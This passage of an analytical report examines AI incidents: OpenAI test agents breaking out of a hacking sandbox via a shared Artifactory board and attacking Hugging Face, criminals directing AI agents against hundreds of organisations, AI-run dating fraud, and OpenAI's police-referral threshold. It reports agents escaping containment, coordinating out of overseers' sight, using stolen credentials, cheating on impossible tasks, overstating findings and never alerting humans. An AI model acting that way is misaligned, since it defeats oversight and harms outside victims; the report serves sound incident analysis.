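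### Signs in May

There is no evidence that anyone saw the account takeovers of 13 May in time to give a warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found traces of them. He thinks catching the activity in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its technical report does mention an agent using a leaked credential to look for a file that day, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further. They found no evidence that it led to a break-in.

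The internal team saw much more in late May, including agents on the internet when the rules forbade it. The sandbox existed to prevent this, so nobody had to predict a break-in at another company to see that it had failed. By itself, an agent using a board might have looked like a curiosity. OpenAI says that cheating is common in training, so most odd behaviour presumably leads to nothing serious.

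The evidence available at the time justified telling the security team, keeping the logs and closing the route, but it did not clearly justify ending all training. What the team members thought, and whether they told anyone, is not public. If they did report it, the failure was in how others handled the report. If they didn't, it may be that nobody had told them a board used by agents was a security matter. OpenAI has since begun drawing up rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

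### The decision not to stop on 27 June

The 27 June alert was ambiguous at first. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a tool that detects attacks will raise many alarms during the test. A network scan on its own might have meant little.

But the security staff investigated and resolved that ambiguity. They linked the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The agents were now acting outside their assigned targets and communicating when they should have been isolated. On-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI's report gives no reason for that advice.

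This looks like the worst decision of the series, even without hindsight. Stopping a test wastes some computing time and delays a result, but staff can restart it. By the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of a serious break-in justifies a step with so little downside, and confirmed movement outside the assigned targets suggests the chance was more than small. On the ladder of responses, that movement warranted a pause, not merely another check.

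Checking the list of administrators on Artifactory would also have been worthwhile. Agents had created two administrator accounts there the evening before, and staff found evidence of the takeover only after the outage, eight days later. The check seems more obvious in hindsight, but after any unexpected scan it is reasonable to ask what else the same agents have reached.

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of receiving an alert that the alert is false. This rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so it can't be used to estimate how many unnecessary pauses the rule would cause.

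### What leaders did not know on 5 July

OpenAI responded firmly to the outage. Within hours of the alert, staff had found the unauthorised administrator, taken the service offline and begun to rebuild it. They also removed the shared password from new research runs and reported the flaw to JFrog. Early results may have looked reassuring, since three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed.

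According to OpenAI, however, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Security staff had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May, but escalation had failed. To leaders who did not know about the board, the takeover could look like a software fault that a repair would fix. Knowing about it would have given them reason to ask why isolated agents were cooperating and whether they would do so again on a repaired service.

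The evidence on 5 July justified more than repairs, because test agents had taken over a service that many other runs depended on, and a longer pause would have caused only a delay. Before restarting, OpenAI could have asked a separate team to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. The team might not have found the next flaw, which nobody knew about. Even so, OpenAI could have removed Artifactory from these tests, as it did after 20 July, or watched the first runs closely enough to notice the new board.

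Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI another reason to check whether its own agents were responsible. It described many short-lived sandboxes and software that seemed to come from security research, and OpenAI had just restarted thousands of hacking agents after some of them had broken out. OpenAI could have searched its records for traffic to Hugging Face without stopping the agents. The chance that it was responsible may have seemed small, though, because the description could have fit many attackers.

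### Agents that objected

The agents were best placed to observe the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few acted on this. One recognised that another agent's actions were malicious and decided not to take part. A second kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, citing ethical risks.

One agent found that it could send email from the application on Modal and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. That one objection was enough for the first agent to drop the idea, but Wijk and colleagues describe no objection that stopped the attack itself.

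None of the agents tried to tell a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents, less than 0.5%, that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the other agents on the board. This was not escalation, because those agents had no authority over the runs and most were involved in the same project.

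The search may have missed some cases, and these agents had no user to talk to and no obvious way to report, so it is unclear how many would have used a reporting channel if OpenAI had provided one. Without such a channel, an agent's refusal to take part warns the operator only if somebody reads the transcripts while the run is still going.

### Which link would have ended the chain

Supplying the missing protein file on 12 May would probably not have prevented the attack, because agents had already written files to Artifactory and other tasks were also impossible. Removing PHASEONE10841 wouldn't have been enough either, since a smaller board already existed. After all eleven main coordinators were suddenly lost on 12 July, the remaining agents continued the attack and copied Hugging Face's source code the next day.

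Fixing the tasks would have done more. OpenAI could have set aside the 198 tasks that no model had solved, or let agents report that a task seemed impossible and stop without penalty. Such changes would have removed most of the pressure to cheat, though perhaps not all, since some agents also cheat on tasks they could solve. In its post on the accident, OpenAI discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of the explanation.

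Erasing the board on 6 July gained OpenAI about two days. One reason may be that agents no longer depended on the old messages. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was open, and in one of the training runs the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Deleting the messages did not undo what the model had learned, just as clearing an assistant's memory in the document experiments left infected documents in circulation. However, PHASEONE10841 seems to have worked out the method from scratch, and Wijk and colleagues did not study training, so nobody knows how much the training mattered. If it mattered a lot, late May was a particularly good time to act, because training of the persistent model did not begin until 11 June.

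Missing safeguards also contributed. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the standard instructions and software from those products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same test. Using them would have changed what the test measured, so a test without them needs a much stronger sandbox.

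The attack as it happened required both the leaked credentials and the flaws at Hugging Face, neither of which OpenAI controlled. But the agents might have found substitutes. They had found six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, and they developed several ways to extract information from Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI did control the route to the internet. In July, Artifactory was the main way out of the sandbox. Without a way out, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they wrote to each other, though they might still have attacked OpenAI's own systems. In May, agents in other runs had also gone out through a separate web service, so OpenAI would have had to make sure that route was closed too.

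The surest way for OpenAI to prevent the attack on Hugging Face was not to restart on 7 July, because the agents that carried it out came from runs launched from that day on. Stopping the earlier run on 27 June would have prevented the outage and perhaps exposed the takeover, but it would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had then kept new runs off the network until it had closed the way out.

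## Deliberate misuse, from one operator to many victims

In deliberate misuse, unlike in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a person gives the order, though it can be very short. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes a hacker who instructed a group of AI agents in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents broke into more than 100 companies' websites within about three weeks in autumn 2026. Security researchers often call such a hacker the operator, but a hacker who uses a company's AI service is only the instigator.

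Misuse can reach many victims through repetition or through a cascade. In repetition, one person attacks many targets separately, and breaking into one doesn't make the next any easier. The number of victims is roughly the number of targets multiplied by the success rate. In a cascade, each break-in provides access to other targets. Closing the original attacker's account may be enough to end repetition, but a cascade can continue for as long as the stolen passwords work.

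### The two Anthropic cases of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal wrote standing instructions on preferred methods and kinds of victim. Claude helped decide which data to take and used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The same process was repeated for each victim.

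Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a larger operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then decided whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

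Two worked examples in the report show how little time these decisions took. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, which took five to twenty minutes of a person's time. That is between 18 and 30 minutes of AI work for each minute of human attention, so one person could in principle supervise about twenty intrusions at once. In practice the number was probably lower, because a person had to check Claude's work, which often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed credentials that didn't work.

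### From dozens of targets to hundreds

The largest cases of 2026 also grew by repetition, but across many more targets. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through its own network of internet sensors, tracked an attack on PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing. PaperCut's maker had announced flaws in the program on 27 August. On 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, set AI agents to work on them, and the agents broke into a real victim in just under four hours. The full campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the following afternoon, the attacker had access to at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

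The attacker gained full control of the victim's network at only 12 of those organisations, or 3%. Where the attacker tried, this took between 5 and 144 minutes, but the attacker didn't follow up on some victims for days. One person's attention seems to have been the limit at that stage. Deliberate misuse can also include accidents. In this operation, the attacker didn't fully control the agents, which had a list of 28 countries to avoid, and 20 of the 440 installations were in those countries.

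The hacker with the short instructions began on 25 September and aimed mainly at online shops. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, estimated that the agents used about $5,000 of computation. They tried more than 1,200 sites and succeeded on about 8% of attempts, at roughly $50 per success. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian account of the case, puts the average cost of an attempt at about $5, including failures. At these prices an attacker has little reason to choose targets carefully. Doubling the budget should roughly double the number of victims until the easy targets run out.

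Agents also succeeded against a shorter, more carefully chosen list of targets. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), one person or a small team attacked at least 19 organisations in August and September, including chip suppliers and human rights groups, and got into 10. Both this group and the hacker used Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. The group often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. But one task came with passwords and other details that someone had already collected, so a short instruction can follow a lot of human work.

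The biggest change since 2025 is in who can notice an attack. In both 2025 cases the attackers used Anthropic's own service. In the PaperCut campaign, OpenAI's agent software directed a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Fagerland suspects that his hacker combined Anthropic's software with another DeepSeek model. In these later cases, the companies that made the software were probably not running the models and might have seen nothing.

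Refusals can push attackers towards models that no AI company can monitor. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that one person attacked hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to do the hacking, so the attacker turned to weaker models on rented processors. In Thailand the agents identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three. The refusals may well have reduced the damage, even though they didn't stop the attacks.

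### When one victim opens the next

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes clearer cascades. Several involve people Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One suspect broke into a company that provides software to other businesses, then used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In a separate case, an attacker reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single provider.

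The scale came from the provider's existing access to its customers. The AI made it faster to understand an unfamiliar system and copy its contents. The second step of these cascades reached a great many customers, but there is less evidence of a third. For growth to continue, the customers' data would have to give attackers access to further organisations, and those organisations to others. The first attacker did copy login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, which could have supported another round of attacks.

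Some chains did go further. Attackers took a victim's AI key, the code that lets a program use a paid AI service, and ran their own agents on it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retailer. The key's owner paid for the AI use, and the traffic looked to the AI company like a legitimate customer's. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist spent a month using only stolen keys to target 42 political parties and related organisations, and broke into at least 14.

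Repetition and cascade can also alternate. A Russian-speaking group stole keys from an AI vendor and immediately began using them. A follow-on campaign then repeated one successful approach against about thirty AI companies in four days. It aimed to gain early access to an unreleased Claude model but never did.

A telecommunications company can also give an attacker a route to many other victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that entered one provider and then attacked 13 organisations whose systems the provider hosted. The human's messages to the agent included "Go on" and "Stop". The agent claimed in its reports to have access to millions of patient records, but it is unclear whether anyone checked this with the victims or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. Agents in the espionage case invented findings,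 so these claims need checking too.

A break-in that the victim only partly repairs can become the seed event for someone else's attack. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made inside a system.

### Fraud and propaganda

Fraud mostly grows by repetition, because deceiving one person seldom gives access to another. In the largest such case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented characters, all powered by Claude, sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 messages per person. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the rest of the service look genuine.

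Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single one showed the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Like the agents that had doubts about attacking Hugging Face, it noticed a problem but didn't escalate it.

Other frauds depend on ordinary advertising. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably in Cambodia, that used paid adverts to bring Indonesian men to a chatbot. Human staff then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate, and asked for money. OpenAI thinks the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though it bases this estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

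Propaganda is the clearest example of the difference between repetition and cascade. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Hardly any real readers responded, although the operation might have found an audience later if Anthropic had not stopped it early.

A smaller Russian operation had a much greater effect. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operation's members said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a member of the European Parliament to propose barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

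Each person in that chain passed the story to a larger audience, and none of them needed to know where it came from. AI contributed little to this growth. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated material was a minority of their work. The same operation ran a research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI believes the local staff did not know who they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

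| Case | Instigator | Operator of the AI | Main intermediaries | Step that gave it scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Anthropic | Claude accounts, stolen credentials | Same process for each victim (repetition) |
| Espionage, 2025 | State-backed group | Anthropic | Claude accounts, stolen credentials | Parallel work on about 30 targets (repetition) |
| PaperCut, 2026 | One attacker | Not known | Rented servers, unpatched software | Launch against a prepared list (repetition) |
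| Online shops, 2026 | One hacker | Not known | Cairn control panels | Very cheap attempts (repetition) |
| 19 chosen targets, 2026 | One person or a small team | Not known | Server in Hong Kong, stolen credentials | Simultaneous intrusions (repetition) |
| Attack through a software provider, 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters member | Anthropic | The provider | Its access to about 200 customers (cascade) |
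| Telecommunications, 2026 | One unidentified person | Not known | The provider's hosting service | Access to hosted organisations (cascade) |
| Political parties, 2026 | One activist | Anthropic | Owners of stolen AI keys | Agents working in parallel (repetition) |
| Dating apps, 2026 | App studio | Anthropic and others | Resellers of AI access, hired workers, app stores | Thousands of automated characters (repetition) |
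| School event, 2026 | Russian operatives | OpenAI | Schools, journalists, a politician | News coverage abroad (cascade) |

### How these operations came to light

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Each task had looked legitimate on its own. Staff spent the next ten days working out how large the operation was, but they banned accounts as they found them instead of waiting until they knew. That seems right, since a mistaken ban is easier to undo than a theft of data.

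Several discoveries in 2026 depended on the attackers' carelessness. Fagerland was looking for Cairn control panels that their users had left open to the internet. From about 2 October, a week after the hacker began, he found around two dozen that people were using maliciously, and he could watch what they did. The hacker's agents were still attacking new sites in mid-October. Security researchers found the telecommunications attack during a routine search for exposed folders, after the agent had been running for more than two weeks. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a case in which an agent accidentally exposed its own files.

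Fagerland was a single observer, but he had seen the attacker's control panel, which was specific enough that a second witness would have added little. Reuters independently identified victims from the same records. Fagerland could not stop the agents, however. An AI company can close an account, but an outside researcher has to persuade victims, hosting companies or the police to act, and a campaign with hundreds of targets requires hundreds of separate warnings. GreyNoise worked with firms that respond to break-ins to notify PaperCut victims around the clock.

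An early warning might have protected many of the PaperCut victims. Nearly 14 hours passed between the first break-in at a real organisation and the launch of the full campaign. The attacker compromised about half of the 440 installations on the second day of the launch, so a warning on the first evening could have protected roughly 200 of them if their owners had acted overnight. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the attacker's two internet addresses for malicious use since early July. Blocking an address takes little effort, so that record alone probably justified blocking it, though this would not have stopped traffic from the other address.

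Some outside warnings did reach a company that could act on them. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A single automated alert can also be enough to start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on a dangerous virus. Staff looked into the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant any harm. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the platform's developer was back within days.

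### Whether companies overstate AI's part

AI companies choose which cases to publish, and a dramatic case also advertises how capable their models are. When Anthropic's 2026 report appeared, a user on X complained that its claims could not be verified, according to The National (2026). Anthropic itself says that the cases are not typical misuse. It also analysed a wider set of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Among these accounts, which include only those it caught, Anthropic found that high-risk users stood out more for how they organised the AI's work than for technical skill.

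The figure of 80–90% also depends on what counts as work. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests, and software makes requests much faster than people do. If choosing targets counted for more, people's share would be larger. Anthropic reported that people in 2026 were still choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money, and that in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

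Attackers' own records can mislead investigators too. The Russian operatives asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, including ones they had played no part in. An AI company that reads only what its users type may believe they caused incidents they only claimed.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's account of how much AI helps attackers was more modest than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers adding AI to their existing methods, and WPTV reported that one of the company's investigators told reporters it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". Anthropic published the espionage case a month later. Both accounts could have been accurate, since each company mainly sees what happens on its own service.

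Outside evidence settles part of the disagreement. It is now hard to doubt that one person can direct AI agents against hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise had its own sensors, and several other teams of investigators had the attackers' files, so none of them had to rely on an AI company's account of what happened. Some victims also confirmed that attackers had got in.

The same investigators give less support to the idea that AI makes attacks more sophisticated. Unit 42 concluded from the 19 chosen targets that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. Anthropic's 2026 report also describes the techniques as familiar. In NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Microsoft official says AI is still not a better hacker than the best human. The number of break-ins can also exaggerate the damage. SharkNinja, one of the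 companies in Fagerland's case, said the hacker had reached a separate site containing only product support information. Security companies also have a financial reason to stress the danger, because they sell protection against such attacks.

None of these cases shows what the same person would have achieved without AI. Criminals were already searching the internet for unpatched systems, and an ordinary program can work through a list of targets quickly. The 26 seconds in the PaperCut campaign may be due more to such automation than to AI. The agents probably made more difference in the four hours before the first break-in, when they turned a public announcement into a working attack.

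The published cases also omit the most careful attackers. Someone who runs a downloaded model and leaves no server exposed would not appear in an AI company's records, and a researcher searching for open control panels would not find them. Victims might notice the break-in but be unable to tell that AI was involved.

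## Violent ChatGPT users and the decision to call the police

When an AI company catches someone using its agents to break into computers, it can often stop the misuse by closing the account. Closing an account does much less when the company fears that a user will attack people in person, because the user loses only a chatbot. Police or relatives may be able to do more, but the company has to decide whether to tell them without knowing if the user's messages are a fantasy, a story or a plan.

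### From the flag to the attack

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* adds that others doubted the case met the standard for a report. That standard was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and the company banned the account.

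Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that people who were at the school during the attack claim leaders vetoed a recommendation from the safety team, and that the choice lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that the mother of a wounded girl said 12 employees wanted to call the authorities. The Journal's account supports only the weaker claim that about a dozen discussed the case and some of them wanted to call. Even if all 12 had wanted to call, their warnings would not have been independent, because they had read the same messages and talked to each other.

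Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public, according to *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary is OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, and Solomon is Canada's AI minister.

On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack.

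British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thinking (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*). OpenAI has given the chat logs to the police, but the province is still trying to obtain them, so outsiders can't judge whether the allegation is true or how alarming the messages would have looked in June. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

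### The changed threshold

O'Leary wrote to the minister on 26 February that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police after consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Under the new criteria, a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI still words the test itself in nearly the same way, promising in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) to notify police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the change is mainly in what evidence can meet the test.

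A rule that requires a threat to be "imminent" can miss early warnings. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. How soon an attack might happen should determine how quickly somebody responds, but the lack of an imminent threat is a poor reason to tell nobody, especially when the company is about to ban the user and may see nothing more of what they write.

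*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked when the new criteria took effect and had received no answer. If OpenAI changed the criteria before 10 February, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned for violence. Staff had debated Van Rootselaar's account at length, so it should have been easy to find. O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", which suggests that the new criteria applied only to new cases.

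### Whether a referral would have helped

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has said the attack could have been prevented. He may be right, although hindsight makes almost any attack look preventable. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, and at one point firearms were temporarily removed, according to Financial Express.

This history supports both sides. OpenAI had the messages and the police had the record of visits, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half the evidence about the July intrusion. The messages and the visits were largely separate evidence, and together they might have justified a closer look than either did alone. But officers might also have visited once more, found nothing they could act on and left, with the attack still months away.

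A British case shows how repeated referrals can fail. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. According to the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), he had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme, and police had responded to five calls to his home. Officials considered each referral separately when they should have considered them together. LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that the public inquiry found he "could and should have been" stopped. Authorities can easily waste the chance a referral gives them to prevent an attack if nobody connects it with what other people have already reported.

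### Users whose cases ended differently

The world knows about Van Rootselaar's chats because she killed people. Three less famous cases give a better idea of what reviewers face.

| User | What OpenAI saw | Decision | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Rootselaar | Scenes of gun violence over several days | Ban, no referral | Killed eight people |
| Student in Tennessee | Apparent planning of a school shooting | Told the police | Nobody can know what the student would otherwise have done |
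| Teenager in Texas | Detailed role-play of a school shooting | No referral | No violence that employees know of |
| Man in Florida | Threats to kill a former girlfriend | Told the FBI | Guilty plea and probation |

The Tennessee and Texas cases come from the Indian newspaper Mint, which also relays the Journal's reporting. After school, the Texas teenager would ask ChatGPT to imagine with him that he was shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT played along for hours. As publicly described, his messages were more specific than Van Rootselaar's, and a reviewer choosing between the two might well have reported him instead.

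The managers may have been wrong to leave him alone, even though he has apparently hurt nobody. If a user like him had a one-in-ten chance of attacking, leaving him alone would still turn out well nine times in ten. The Tennessee case is just as hard to judge, because a prevented attack and a false alarm can look the same to outsiders.

In March 2026, the Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, but federal agents did not give his messages to the county sheriff until May, after his deadline had passed. The woman told deputies that he had kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone, and a judge sentenced him to eight years' probation. His lawyer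 said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he did.

This referral uncovered crimes, whether or not he would have killed anyone. The delay is still worrying. It isn't clear when OpenAI reported him, so the delay may have been at the company, at the FBI or at both.

### From dozens of referrals to hundreds

Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint. On 30 October 2026, the company announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would make 800 referrals a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

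The looser criteria probably explain much of the rise, but OpenAI may also have had more users or better detection. The two figures may not count the same things. The first figure came from people familiar with the company's work. OpenAI did not say how many of its 200 referrals concerned a threat to one person and how many concerned plots against many people.

No published figures show how many of the referrals were justified. OpenAI wrote that they "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which may be the case described above, as both were in the same county. The other was about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities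 held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who reviewed the Florida messages also saw only the user's side. This is a serious gap in the evidence. An investigator deciding whether a user was making a plan or continuing a story should know if ChatGPT had been playing a character and asking what happened next.

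### How many innocent users for each attacker

Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot, and that each year 50 of them discuss killing someone with it and then try to do so. The company can set a strict or a loose threshold for referring users to the police. The error rates below are invented to make the total number of referrals similar to OpenAI's before and after the change.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
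|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred, out of 50 | 5 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| Other users referred, out of about 500 million | 20 (1 in 25 million) | 775 (1 in 645,000) |
| Total referrals | 25 | 800 |
| Other users referred for each attacker | 4 | 31 |

Under the loose threshold, only one in 645,000 harmless users is referred to the police, but by Bayes' rule about 97% of the people referred would never have attacked. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one would identify 20 more attackers but add 755 referrals of harmless users, or about 38 for each additional attacker.

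These ratios depend heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. If there were 5 instead of 50, the company would refer 310 other users for each attacker under the loose threshold, at the same error rates. Police will also not stop every attacker they hear about. With 50 attackers, if the police stopped one in four of the attackers referred to them, the company would refer 124 other users for each attack prevented.

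"Innocent" means only that the user would not have attacked. Some of the 775 would be guilty of stalking or making threats, some would be in a crisis and might welcome help, and some would be writing novels. The share of justified referrals could therefore be much higher than 3%. Whether the unjustified referrals are acceptable depends on what happens to the people referred. Many people would accept 124 polite conversations to prevent a school shooting, but they probably wouldn't accept 124 armed raids.

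### The dispute inside OpenAI

In summer 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to settle the criteria for calling the police, using about ten cases as examples. According to Mint, the investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, a view that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly expressed inside the company.

The case for privacy starts with the many people who tell a chatbot violent thoughts that they have told nobody else and will never act on. If they learn that a company may pass these thoughts to the police, some will stop talking, including people whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to seek help. Reviewers see only text, and can't ask a teacher what a student is like or check whether there is a gun in the house. OpenAI has argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.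 The visit could go much worse if the officers arrive expecting a gunman. Some harm also happens before anyone establishes the facts, as with the farmer's 54 days in custody.

Police can also handle only so many reports. Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry that police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. The comparison is loose, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have proposed reporting every violent chat. Still, officers who receive hundreds of weak reports have less time for the strong ones. Dangerous users may also switch to models that run on their own computers, as some hackers have done, where no company would see their messages.

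On the other hand, employees who want to report more often don't have to be sure that a user is dangerous, because they are asking someone with more information to look. The police can check for guns, earlier visits and complaints from neighbours, none of which appear in a chat. The user has also already lost some privacy by the time OpenAI's staff read the messages. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. Most mistaken visits are also far less harmful than a death. If OpenAI bans a user without telling the police, the people the user might hurt get no warning.

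The families' lawyers say OpenAI was reluctant because it wanted to protect its reputation. OpenAI denies this. The privacy argument would deserve an answer even if some of the people making it were worried about the company's image.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the call. If a trained officer or a mental health worker makes a quiet first check, the case for privacy is much weaker. If the police file the report and do nothing, there is little benefit to justify the loss of privacy. The old threshold does look too strict, because it seems to have relied on users typing out details that a real attacker might keep to themselves, but that doesn't show that the new one is right.

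OpenAI has added some steps short of calling the police. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases, and since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Alerting a parent is gentler than calling the police, but it can't always replace a police call, because parents may be unable to stop an attack and may be in danger themselves, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

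### Data that would show whether the lower threshold works

A single year's attack count would not show whether the loose threshold helped. In the hypothetical example, the loose threshold finds 20 more attackers and the police stop five of them, but chance alone would typically move a yearly total of about 50 attacks up or down by seven.

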